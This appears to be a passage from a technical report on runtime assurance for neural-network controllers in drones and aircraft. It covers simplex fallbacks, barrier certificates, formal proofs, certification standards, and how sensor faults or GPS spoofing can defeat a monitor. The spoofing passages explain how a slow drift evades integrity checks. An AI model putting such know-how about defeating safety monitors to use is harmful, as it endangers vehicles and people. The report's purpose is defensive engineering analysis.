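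A study of electrical power is a stronger test, because the researchers tried to make the neural network fail. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) simulated a small power grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The network controlled the voltage from the solar panels, which had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts. The backup was a safe but slower conventional controller. In the simplest grid, the backup took 102 milliseconds to bring the voltage to its target, while the network took 68 milliseconds.

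The researchers proved the backup safe with a barrier certificate, a barrier function that proves a particular controller keeps the system in the safe set. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor estimates the function's value one step later if the network's command goes through. It subtracts the largest error the estimate could contain and switches to the backup if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the system is so near the edge of its operating range that the error bound might not hold.

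To check that the monitor did not switch too early, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The monitor switched to the backup after 127.4 steps on average. Without the switch, the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2 steps, about 9 milliseconds later.

Neural networks can behave well in one state and badly in another that is almost identical. They then attacked the network by looking for such states, calculating which small change to its inputs would most worsen its choice of command. From 100,000 starting states, the attack found 8, 6 and 5 harmful ones for three different versions of the grid. All 19 led to a broken voltage limit when the network had sole control, but none did with the fallback switched on, and the network regained control within a fraction of a second each time.

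In 100 ordinary runs of each version, the network never triggered the fallback. A developer who relied on those runs would have found no reason to add one, even though the dangerous states existed. The attack runs started from those harmful states, so the monitor had correct information about the system. An attacker who falsified the readings of a sensor shared by the network and the monitor would pose a different problem.

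### Retraining after each intervention

As the section on ground collision avoidance noted, a network that has steered towards a ridge may do so again when it regains control. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) try to prevent this by retraining the network while the backup is flying.

In shadow mode, the network keeps proposing commands while the backup steers the vehicle. At each step the software simulates what the network's command would have done. It gives the command a large penalty if it would have required an intervention, and otherwise scores it on performance. It then adjusts the network. The simplex proof still holds even though the network changes mid-mission.

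Their main test was a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The rover had 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 m/s. Its backup braked to a halt, turned to a safe heading and drove away. The network regained control once the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. Over 10,000 runs, the monitor switched to the backup in 456, and the backup drove for a total of 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update to the network. The researchers then tested the network without its fallback from the same 1,000 starting points at several stages:

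| Outcome in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have needed the backup | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates improved the network more than another three million steps of ordinary training did. Phan and colleagues explain that retraining concentrates on the situations the vehicle encounters, while ordinary training covers a wider range.

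The researchers also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes, and deliberately under-trained its network. The backup turned off the insulin pump, since a dose can't be taken back once given. It intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. In a separate test of the networks without the backup, all 1,000 runs with the original network reached a state from which the backup could not have prevented dangerously low blood sugar, while none with the retrained network did.

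These are the most encouraging results for a drone that has to continue its mission after an intervention. However, the rover needed almost two hours of driving under the backup, at ten steps a second, to learn, and a drone on one sortie will not have that time. The obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout training and testing. When Damare and colleagues used a similar method on the power grid, the neural network remained vulnerable to some of the harmful states if it regained control too quickly. Retraining with a longer period under the backup removed all of these vulnerabilities.

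### Does the network come to depend on its fallback?

Developers can also switch on the fallback from the start of the network's trial-and-error training, when one bad command can destroy a real vehicle. The fallback prevents this, but it also changes what the network learns.

After each step, the training software records what the network observed, which command it chose and what score followed. If the network commands a crash and the fallback prevents it, recording the network's command with the good score that followed reinforces the command to crash. Subtracting a penalty from the score for the intervention trains the network to avoid needing the fallback. The software could instead record the fallback's command, but then the training data would contain no examples of the mistake.

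Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues compared these options in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). (An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes.) They trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, and docking a spacecraft in two and in three dimensions. They used two learning algorithms, four kinds of fallback and ten random seeds (the starting numbers that determine chance events in training). They tested each trained agent 100 times with its fallback and 100 times without it.

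They found that agents sometimes become dependent on the fallback. The table gives average success rates for docking agents that trained with one of the algorithms and a simulation-based simplex switch:

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training? | Success with fallback | Success without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
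| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The pendulum agents in the same comparison succeeded every time, with or without the fallback. Only some seeds produced agents that depended on the fallback, so a developer can't tell from the method alone whether a particular network does. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

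Agents can also depend on a fallback even when removing it barely changes their success rate. With a switch that used a precomputed region, agents trained without the penalty docked in two dimensions 85 per cent of the time with the fallback and 83 per cent without it. In an average run of 349 steps, the fallback intervened 242 times. Without it, the agents broke a speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps. Agents trained with the penalty needed about one intervention per run, and broke a limit about once per run without the fallback.

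Recording the fallback's command instead of the network's during training worked badly in several cases. In the two-dimensional task with that same switch, agents trained this way never docked under the algorithm that otherwise gained more from fallbacks. Phan and colleagues found a similar problem with a pendulum and two other algorithms. Every network trained on the fallback's commands proposed an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs, usually within about 15 steps, while networks penalized for unsafe commands during training never proposed one in the tests.

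Training in simulation with no fallback, and penalising the agent for breaking limits, worked best overall. Where training has to stay safe throughout, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a fallback and penalising the agent for each intervention. They also found that simplex switches suited training better than correcting filters, because a switch doesn't intervene until the last moment and so the agent encounters a wider range of situations.

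Whether a network's dependence on its fallback matters is open to argument. The safety proof still holds for a dependent network, and some developers treat the reliance as a benefit. To reduce communication, *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained networks that choose how long to wait before sending the next command. The fallback let them wait longer. When the researchers switched off the fallback and its penalty, the average wait became shorter by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 on the three tasks.

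The case against letting a network depend on its fallback is stronger for military aircraft. A fallback can fail, as Auto GCAS did near Osan, and the aircraft would then lose both protections, because a network that depends on the fallback never learned to keep away from the limit. Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, told Defense News that pilots still have to watch the terrain when they fly with Auto GCAS. Developers could hold a network to the same standard by testing it in simulation with the fallback off and counting the limits it breaks as well as the missions it completes.

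### The failures a fallback catches

A fallback catches any bad command that would break a limit the monitor checks, whatever the cause. The bad commands came from poorly trained controllers in the rover and the artificial pancreas, a deliberate attack on the power grid, and a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona. The monitors worked without information about these causes, but they needed an accurate reading of the system's state, a correct model of how it behaves and a backup that could still work.

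A fallback can therefore catch a mistake that nobody foresaw, as long as the mistake leads to a limit set in advance. A monitor that enforced a minimum separation would catch an agent like the AlphaDogfight winner, which had never learned the rules for head-on passes, provided the backup could still turn the aircraft away in time. But such a monitor could have missed a problem that pilots noticed on the X-62A, where an agent closed too fast for its gun shots. The agent could have done that without coming within 1,000 feet of its opponent.

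## What must be proved about the fallback itself?

A fallback moves the burden of proof from the learned controller to the software that guards it. Hobbs and colleagues sum up the problem as "who checks the checker?" A second monitor would need checking too, and identical copies don't help much because they share the same design mistakes. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, cites evidence from nuclear plants that such mistakes are the main shared weakness of digital control systems. The checker itself therefore has to be proved correct, which is why simplex designers keep it simple.

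### Four things to prove

The proof has to cover the monitor's prediction, the switch, the backup and the delay before the backup takes effect.

The monitor must never predict a safer outcome than the vehicle will achieve. A monitor that simulates the backup checks a series of points along the path, and Hobbs and colleagues note that this does not strictly prove the path is safe between them. If two aircraft can close at 20 m/s and the points are a tenth of a second apart, their separation could fall a metre below both checked values. Designers can use finer steps or add that metre to the minimum separation.

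The switch must send exactly one command to the vehicle in every cycle, including cycles in which the network sends nothing or sends nonsense.

Engineers must prove that the backup works from every state in which it might take over, including unlikely ones. Jäger and colleagues point out that a simplex design can let the unverified controller operate only within the region where engineers have certified the backup. If the proof covers only part of the region where the backup works, it restricts the learned controller more than necessary and reduces performance.

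The delay lasts from when a sensor takes a reading until the backup's command moves the control surfaces, and the vehicle keeps travelling during that time.

Engineers also have to show that the program in the aircraft matches the design they verified. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), by researchers at NASA and the software company Galois, covers this step for monitors by proving that the compiled code matches its specification. The specification still has to be right, and Hobbs and colleagues cite the view that writing specifications is arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems.

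### Proving the parts separately

Engineers usually prove this in parts. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove that each component guarantees a stated result as long as its inputs meet stated assumptions. They then check that every assumption follows from another component's guarantee.

Take the drone that must stay 30 metres from its leader. Suppose the two can close at up to 20 m/s and the backup can brake at 5 m/s². Braking then uses up 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m, so the backup must take over with at least 70 m left. The other figures in this table are also illustrative:

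| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation unit | The satellite signal is sound | The measured distance is within 2 m of the true one |
| Monitor | That accuracy, and a closing speed of at most 20 m/s | An alarm before the true distance falls below 74 m |
| Decision logic | An alarm at 74 m or more | The backup has control within 0.2 s, before the distance falls below 70 m |
| Backup controller | Control from at least 70 m | The distance never falls below 30 m |

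If the monitor checks ten times a second, it has to raise the alarm when the measured distance drops below 78 m. That allows 2 m for navigation error, 2 m for the wait until the next check and 4 m for the switch.

If a new computer needs half a second to switch, the drone covers 10 m in that time instead of 4 m, and the alarm threshold rises to 84 m. The backup's proof still holds. Without the table, engineers might install the slower computer without noticing that it had used up the margin.

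Some assumptions, such as that the satellite signal is sound, cannot be guaranteed by any part of the drone. The next section covers what happens when such an assumption is false.

### A machine-checked proof from NASA

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center proved the simplex argument in general form with PVS, a theorem prover that accepts a proof only if every step follows from logical rules. Their model combines the vehicle's continuous motion with the software's discrete decisions. It leaves the learned controller unspecified and assumes the monitor checks the vehicle only at intervals of up to τ seconds.

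Anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a particular vehicle has three things left to prove:

1. At the start, the vehicle is safe, and either the monitor's condition for trusting the learned controller holds or the backup could take over.
2. Whatever the learned controller does between two checks, a vehicle that starts safe stays safe and ends in a state where the monitor's condition holds or the backup could take over.
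3. From any state where the backup could take over, it keeps the vehicle safe for as long as it runs.

If the design hands control back to the learned controller, a fourth requirement is that the monitor's condition must hold again whenever the backup gives up control. A separate theorem shows that some run of the system returns to the learned controller, but not that every run does.

One of their examples is a delivery drone that meets another aircraft head-on between buildings. The backup slides the drone sideways until the two can pass. The learned controller may stay in charge while the distance ahead is greater than

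D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)),

where D is the required separation, V the top speed of each aircraft and A the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time the drone needs to move D metres sideways. With a 30 m separation, 10 m/s, 5 m/s² and a check every tenth of a second, the limit is about 101 m. Every extra second between checks adds 20 m.

In another example, the backup turns an aircraft around and flies it to the centre of a circular zone. The proof requires a warning band outside the zone, as wide as two turning radii plus the distance flown between checks. For an aircraft moving at 20 m/s along each axis, turning at 0.2 radians per second and checked every half second, that is nearly 300 m. The zone needs a radius of more than 400 m. In a smaller zone, the centre could lie inside the aircraft's turning circle, and the aircraft could not leave its turn on a straight path to the centre.

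In the third example, where a drone follows a leader, the team could complete the proof only after adding a new requirement, a maximum time between checks.

The paper's version of that example appears to contain an error. Suppose the speeds can differ by 20 m/s, the follower brakes at 5 m/s², the minimum separation is 30 m and the monitor checks every half second. The follower could close 10 m before the next check and 40 m while braking, so the learned controller should lose control at 80 m. The printed formula gives 69.4 m, and it gives a shorter distance when checks are less frequent. A follower that relied on it could end up 19 m from the leader. The mistake may be only in the paper and not in the team's published PVS files, but an engineer who copied the printed formula into a monitor would have an unsafe fallback that appeared to be proved safe.

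Each proof in these examples also assumes a limit on the learned controller's speed, so the controller is not quite a black box. A separate limiter would have to enforce the limit, and that limiter would need its own proof.

### Doing without a proved backup

The backup is often the hardest part to prove. For vehicles with nonlinear motion, there is no direct method for building a trusted backup and its switching rule. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) therefore drops the requirement that the backup be trusted. The backup can be a neural network, and can even be wrong, because the system always keeps the last plan that passed a check.

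A plan here is a finite list of commands, the last of which repeats for ever. A plan is permanently safe if the vehicle breaks no limit while following the list or at any time afterwards. The system starts with one such plan in memory and repeats these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller builds a plan that begins with that command and then tries to bring the vehicle to safety.
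3. The decision module simulates the plan and checks whether it is permanently safe.
4. If the plan passes in time, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the stored plan stays.
5. The vehicle carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command from the list unless it is the only one left.

The stored plan is permanently safe at the start. After the vehicle carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe, and the module replaces it only with another plan that has passed its check. The vehicle therefore always has a safe plan to follow, however badly both controllers behave. This holds even if the backup crashes or gets stuck in a loop, provided it can't bring down the module as well.

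A module that rejected every new plan would still be safe, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. It states that the learned controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to stay safe, the backup always finds one, and the module never rejects a good plan.

The decision module still needs a proof of correctness, and it now does more than an ordinary monitor. Someone also has to supply the first safe plan and an accurate model of the vehicle.

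### F-16s on a collision course

The main experiment spaced simulated F-16s evenly around a circle, all at the same height and flying towards the centre at 807 feet per second. The primary controller sent each aircraft to the far side. The backup consisted of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had mainly analysed it with two aircraft, so the experiment used one copy for every pair. The first safe plan was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles for ever.

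The required separation was 1,500 feet. The table gives the closest any two aircraft came, first with the networks' advice applied directly and then with the stored-plan check:

| Aircraft | Starting circle | Networks alone | Black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks sent the aircraft on much wider detours than they needed. With fifteen, the aircraft began flying in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

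These results are impressive for an unreliable backup, but each comes from a single simulated scenario in which the module's model exactly matched the simulated world. One central module also controlled all the aircraft. Finding a plan that stays safe forever is much harder when one of the aircraft belongs to an enemy.

Computing time is another obstacle. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft on a laptop. Checking a one-minute plan for fifteen aircraft would therefore take about 16 seconds, but the controllers made a new decision every two seconds. Faster code and more processors would help. Without them, late checks would leave the aircraft safe but still following old plans, possibly the one that has them circling.

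The check gets harder when the model is uncertain, because the module must then calculate every state the vehicles might reach. This took about two milliseconds for seven simple simulated robots with 28 variables in total. The fifteen F-16s have 240 variables and far more complicated motion, and Mehmood and colleagues say the calculation is currently intractable for large systems of that kind.

### Learning when to switch

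Another way around the difficulty is to train the switching rule itself, but the one Miller and colleagues trained had only a partial proof, as described earlier.

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* trains a rule to decide when a six-rotor drone should cut its motors and release a parachute. The rule loses one point if the drone leaves its permitted corridor and a smaller amount, α, for releasing the parachute. If α is 0.1, the best-scoring rule will, roughly speaking, keep flying whenever the chance of leaving the corridor is under 10 per cent. Even a perfectly trained rule would therefore allow the drone to leave the corridor sometimes.

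They avoided deep networks so that engineers could inspect the learned rule, a weighted sum of nine quantities such as speed, wind and distance to the boundary. In their first attempts, the rule released the parachute on every flight. Training worked once they started it from flights controlled by a simple rule that released the parachute at a fixed distance from the boundary. The learned rule outperformed that fixed-distance rule in simulated wind that blew an unprotected drone out of its corridor about a quarter of the time.

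This may be a better switch in practice, but the evidence for it is a success rate in winds like those used in training, rather than a step-by-step proof. Checking a learned component while the system runs can perhaps recover some of that proof. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) does this for learned certificates, such as the barrier functions described earlier, by verifying them only for the stretch just ahead of the system, with no calculation beforehand.

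### The standard for unmanned aircraft

The main published standard is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM lists it as the active edition, which replaced one from 2017. It applies to any "complex function" that developers did not build to accepted aviation practice, including learned controllers and off-the-shelf autopilots.

ASTM bases the level of rigour for the monitor, switch and backup on how dangerous a failure of the complex function would be. If a network's mistakes could destroy the aircraft, the fallback must in effect go through the strict development process that the network did not. The same applies to the input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor or backup can use it.

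Designers must also work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which a monitor can detect trouble and a backup can recover from it, and may use the fallback only in those conditions. The formula for coverage combines the conditions that all the monitors cover, does the same for the backups, and takes the overlap. With several hazards, it would be wise to calculate coverage separately for each, since a monitor that detects terrain is no use with a backup that handles only geofences.

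The timing rule is broader than NASA's τ and requires designers to quantify every delay from sensor input to the end of recovery. The delivery robot described earlier, which strayed from its path, shows why all of these delays matter.

The ASTM standard sets no general figure for an acceptable false alarm rate or failure rate. Designers turn the standard into requirements for their own aircraft, write those into the specification and verify them, and that verification provides the evidence. ASTM also warns against using a fallback to make up for a badly designed complex function. The 2021 edition lets developers upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal change to the approval.

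### The military airworthiness handbook

US military aircraft have to meet the criteria in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C, which was not written with neural networks in mind. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking, Hobbs and colleagues (2023) tried to show how a network with a correcting filter could comply.

The handbook assumes that engineers verify the controller and the vehicle and conclude that the aircraft is safe. Rowanhill and colleagues instead use a shorter list of properties for the network, a full set for the filter, and a simpler set for the vehicle. In sections 14 and 15, they found two criteria that a network could not easily meet by the usual methods. Under criterion 14.3.3, engineers must evaluate whether the software contributes to hazards, and under 15.2.3 they must plan how to verify all of the system's functions.

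The assurance argument for the filter is a tree of claims, with evidence supporting each branch. The top claim is that the combined system stays safe even when the network gives an unsafe command. The claims below it are that every command passes through the filter, that the filter's method is sound, and that engineers derived the barrier functions correctly. The authors count 51 pieces of evidence that the argument needs, including mathematical proofs, simulation results and peer reviews. The claim that the safety limits are the right ones is supported by a written specification, peer review and an official's signature.

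The argument satisfies 14.3.3 only in part, because the filter prevents only the hazards that its limits describe. The team also ran out of time to analyse other important sections, including 4 and 6, which cover systems and control behaviour. The design was not for a particular aircraft, and the paper reports no decision by an airworthiness authority, so it is best read as a worked proposal. A simplex switch would need a different argument, though Rowanhill and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found such a switch could meet the handbook's criteria for a simple adaptive controller.

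### Civil guidance in 2025 and 2026

Civil regulators have concentrated on the learned component itself. *GURU* lists guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2024 and from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2024 and 2026. It describes a joint process standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE as still in development. Under these documents, learned components go through a development process with independent verification.

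According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on neural network hardware, the joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 should become an accepted way to comply with EASA's rules. Developers would design and validate the learned model, then verify it again on the flight hardware.

A fallback would therefore add to the evidence about the network without replacing it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a similar division, in which testing and verification before deployment supply the limits and thresholds that a simplex monitor then enforces. It argues that no amount of prior evidence can guarantee that a learned system will meet only situations its developers anticipated.

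### When to leave the fallback out

Runtime assurance adds cost, parts and openings for attack, and Hobbs and colleagues concede that certifying a system that uses it can take more testing or evidence. The openings for attack matter on a military drone because the switch can overrule everything else on board. An enemy who learned how to trigger it could turn drones back without tampering with the network.

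The earlier advice was to leave out the fallback where a simple controller would do or engineers can check the complex one exhaustively. The fallback may also be a needless complication if the system is not critical to safety or the mission. Runtime assurance may be appropriate when a critical system needs a complex controller that nobody can certify by ordinary means.

A fallback can make a simple controller less safe, because the fallback can cause crashes by acting when it shouldn't. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a fallback prevents 98 per cent of the crashes its primary controller would cause, but causes one itself every 100,000 hours. A neural network that would crash every 10,000 hours alone would then crash about every 83,000 hours. A simple autopilot that would crash once in a million hours alone would crash about once in 100,000, ten times as often.

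## What happens when the monitor's sensors or model are wrong?

A fallback can work as designed and still let the vehicle crash, because the proofs in the previous section apply only to a model of the vehicle and to its sensor readings. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system deviates significantly from it.

In the wall example, the deviation can be very small. At 50 m from the wall and 9.95 m/s, the monitor refuses full acceleration, the backup brakes at 1 m/s² and the vehicle stops half a metre short. The table changes one fact at a time and leaves the software alone:

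| What is wrong | True state when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 m away, 9.95 m/s | Stops 0.5 m short |
| Position sensor reads 1 m too far | 49 m away, 9.95 m/s | Hits the wall at 1 m/s |
| Speed sensor reads 0.1 m/s too slow | 50 m away, 10.05 m/s | Hits the wall at 1 m/s |
| Brakes are 10 per cent weak | 50 m away, 9.95 m/s | Hits the wall at 3 m/s |

In every row the monitor receives the same readings and makes the right decision for them.

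With weak brakes, the vehicle slows by 0.9 m/s each second instead of 1, and h, the measure of spare stopping distance, falls below zero after about half a second. A monitor that kept measuring could detect this, but the backup is already braking as hard as it can. The faulty position sensor gives the monitor no such warning, and still shows a metre to go when the vehicle hits the wall.

The example is severe because the vehicle is at the very edge of its safe set, and a simplex switch is designed not to trigger until that point. At 9 m/s the vehicle would have 9.5 m to spare, and none of these errors would cause a crash.

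### How a military aircraft comes to differ from its model

Auto GCAS uses a model of the aircraft's performance to decide when to start its 5 g pull-up. In the 45-degree dive at 250 m/s described earlier, that pull-up takes about 470 m of height. If battle damage limits the aircraft to 4 g, the same formula gives about 620 m. A recovery that starts at 550 m would then be too late to prevent a crash, although it would be early enough for an undamaged aircraft.

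Weight that the model leaves out has a similar effect. If the wing is already producing all the lift it can, an aircraft 20 per cent heavier than modelled gets about 4.2 g instead of 5 and needs about 590 m. Ice reduces the lift a wing can produce before it stalls and can also block the probes that measure airspeed, so the model and the sensors may be wrong at the same time.

Terrain data also goes out of date. A mast built after the survey is missing from the map, and the safety buffer covers it only if the buffer is taller than the mast. A navigation error is similarly dangerous even when the map is perfect, because the software looks up the ground height for the wrong place.

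The delivery robot's failure to stay on its circular path, described earlier, is a measured case of model error.

### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite navigation is easy for an enemy to attack because, as the airline association IATA notes, its signals are weak. Jamming stops the receiver from picking up the satellites, while spoofing sends it false satellite signals that produce a wrong position, altitude and time (Boeing, 2026).

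Jamming satellite signals can disable an airliner's terrain warning system. These systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map, much as Auto GCAS does, but they alert the pilot instead of taking over. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, their forward-looking function relies on satellite positioning. Fear of Landing's *GPS Jamming, Stop Buzzer, and the Crash Near Sierra Blanca* (2026) quotes a 2025 report from a crew approaching Albuquerque at night during military jamming. Both satellite receivers stopped working, and so did the terrain warning system. The captain refused to make a visual approach among mountains without it, and the crew landed by following a radio beam from the ground, which does not depend on satellites.

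Spoofing can be worse because the system keeps running. The FAA says crews may be unable to identify or deselect the false signal, and that spoofing can set off repeated terrain alerts they cannot mute. They must then ignore the alerts or fly the evasive manoeuvre the rules require. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, has circulated the findings of a 2024 workgroup that ranked degraded ground proximity warning as the greatest safety concern from spoofing. The warning system still did not work correctly after the true signal returned, and the workgroup called the number of false alerts "astounding".

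An automatic fallback fed by the same data would turn each false alert into a pull-up. Repeated climbs would also expose a low-flying drone to radar, so a spoofer could spoil its mission without crashing it. The opposite error, a pull-up that comes too late, is more dangerous. In the 45-degree dive, Auto GCAS has to start its pull-up within a height band of about 265 m. If spoofing makes the aircraft appear more than 265 m higher than it is, even the earliest pull-up the designers allow would come too late.

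The US Army seems to treat a missing signal as safer than a false one. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) quotes no official policy, but it reports that some tests at White Sands Missile Range involve spoofing and that the Army placed powerful jammers along the perimeter to drown out the false signals before they could mislead civilian aircraft. An airline crew that knows it has lost satellite navigation can turn to other instruments.

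A GPS receiver cannot always distinguish spoofing from jamming. *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a manual page from the avionics maker Garmin, explains that a spoofer who only partly captures the receiver causes effects much like jamming. If the spoofer captures the receiver fully and goes undetected, the receiver gives misleading guidance for as long as the false signals last.

### Why a shared sensor can defeat both controllers

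The safety argument for a simplex architecture depends on the monitor having correct information. If the monitor and the learned controller rely on the same sensor, one fault can cause a bad command and also keep the monitor from detecting it.

The drone must stay at least 30 m from its leader, and the monitor from the previous section raises its alarm at a measured distance of 78 m. The network tries to hold position 100 m away. If a spoofer captures the drone's receiver and shifts its reported position 60 m further from the leader, the measured distance rises to 160 m. The network then closes in until the measurement falls to 100 m, when the true distance is 40 m. The monitor uses the same measurement, so it raises no alarm. If the drone then drifts closer, the alarm comes at a true distance of 18 m, well inside the 30 m limit.

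A single shared sensor that fails once in 1,000 hours leaves the drone exposed that often. If two separate sensors each fail at that rate, independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. Two satellite receivers don't fail independently, because the same jammer blocks both. Replacing one with a radar that measures the distance to the leader directly would provide that independence, but the radar adds weight, and its transmissions could reveal the drone.

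Civil aircraft already share data in this way. IATA lists both the flight management system, which guides the aircraft along its route, and the terrain warning system as relying on satellite positioning. Airline pilots can also check by looking out of the window. A drone could make a similar check with a camera that matches the ground below to stored images, though cloud would block its view.

### What happened on the Boeing 737 MAX

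The best-known case of automation acting on a faulty sensor is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push it back down and make the aircraft handle like the previous 737. MCAS was not a runtime assurance system, because it did not check commands against a safe set.

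MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down when one sensor reported too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019, that sensor gave falsely high readings shortly after take-off. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

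The first version of MCAS was harder to trigger by mistake because it was meant to act only when a steep angle coincided with unusually high g-forces. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, where g-forces are normal. Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions by removing the g-force requirement, which meant that a single sensor could trigger it. Boeing also let MCAS move the tail four times as far as the original safety analysis stated. Its designers had assumed that pilots would react to an unexpected activation within three seconds.

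A fallback's designers could easily make the same series of changes. Each time they let it act in more conditions or use more force, a bad reading can do more harm. If engineers first let a monitor order a gentle turn and later let it order a 5 g pull-up, they need to analyse its failures again.

Boeing's fix compares the two angle sensors the aircraft already had. MCAS now stays off if they disagree, acts only once for each event, and gives way to a pilot who pulls back on the control column. Switching MCAS off does little harm, since regulators who tested the MAX without it in 2020 suggested that the aircraft might not have needed it to meet certification standards. But a drone that relies on a fallback to contain an unverified network loses that protection if the fallback switches off.

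### Checking the data, and what to do when it fails

Boeing's comparison of two sensors is a simple form of integrity monitoring, which means checking that data is good enough to act on. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "failure monitor" that watches for failed or stale signals and prevents the fallback from acting on them. At 250 m/s, a position reading half a second old is 125 m behind the aircraft.

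When two sensors disagree, the monitor can detect a fault but not tell which sensor has it. Three sensors allow a majority vote, but three satellite receivers picking up the same false signal would all report the same wrong position. Good checks therefore compare different kinds of measurement. Boeing's presentation on interference lists an abnormal difference between ground speed and airspeed among the effects crews have observed. The difference should be no larger than the wind speed, so a satellite ground speed of 330 m/s alongside an airspeed of 250 m/s would imply a wind of at least 80 m/s, which is implausible at low level.

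Height above ground provides another check. If the navigation unit gives an altitude of 1,500 m and the map puts the ground at 400 m, a downward-pointing radar should read about 1,100 m. If it reads 900 m, the position, the altitude or the map is wrong, but the comparison can't show which. The check also fails in a steep bank, as does the radar-based warning on the F-16 that crashed in Michigan.

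A spoofer can stay within the tolerance of such checks by shifting the reported position slowly. Motion sensors drift, so software that compares them with the satellite position has to accept some disagreement. If it accepts half a metre per second, or about one nautical mile an hour, a spoofer could move the reported position sideways at that rate without raising an alarm. After ten minutes, the aircraft would be 300 m from where its computers place it. In a narrow valley, it could then fly into a ridge while its software computes a clear path.

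If the check does detect bad data, the failure monitor switches the protection off, as happened to Auto GCAS near Osan. The learned controller then stays in command, possibly using the same bad data. An enemy who can jam the receiver can also use this to turn the fallback off.

Designers can instead let the fallback keep running on motion sensors alone and widen its margins as the position grows less certain. With the drift above, it would need 300 m of extra sideways clearance after ten minutes, which is workable over a plain but probably not in a valley. Alternatively, when the drone loses trustworthy data, it can start a backup manoeuvre that needs only a rough position, such as a climb above the highest ground for many kilometres around. This would let the drone survive more often, but it would complete fewer missions.

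### Planning for a bounded error

Designers can also account for model error in the safety proof. They add a disturbance, w, to the model to represent whatever the equations leave out, such as wind or weak brakes, and prove safety for every value of w within a stated range. They could instead build a more detailed model, but Hobbs and colleagues caution that this can become exhausting and that the new model is sometimes less accurate than the simpler one it replaced.

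In the wall example, suppose an error w between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s² is added to the commanded acceleration. The worst case, 0.1, reduces full braking from 1 to 0.9 m/s², the same as having brakes that are 10 per cent weak. The test for the safe set becomes −1.8x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0, and the highest safe speed at 50 m drops from 10 m/s to about 9.5. At 9.95 m/s the vehicle would now be outside the set, so a monitor that enforced the new test from the start would already have intervened.

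A safety filter can handle the same disturbance with a robust barrier function, which requires the barrier condition to hold for every permitted w. The condition is linear in w, so in this example the filter has to check only the two extreme values. At 50 m and 9 m/s, the earlier filter allowed a slight acceleration of 0.06, while the robust version commands half braking.

A monitor that simulates its backup has to replace its single forecast path with a reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could reach under any permitted disturbance. In the wall example, the possible positions span 2.5 m after five seconds of braking and 10 m after ten seconds. The monitor accepts a command only if the whole set stays clear and ends in the backup set. Computing the set exactly is usually too hard, so software encloses it in a box. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that finds the box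 with one simulation of a system with twice as many variables. For the formation problem with eight variables, that means simulating 16 and then checking up to 256 corners of the box. The box also includes states the vehicle could never reach, which makes the monitor more cautious than necessary.

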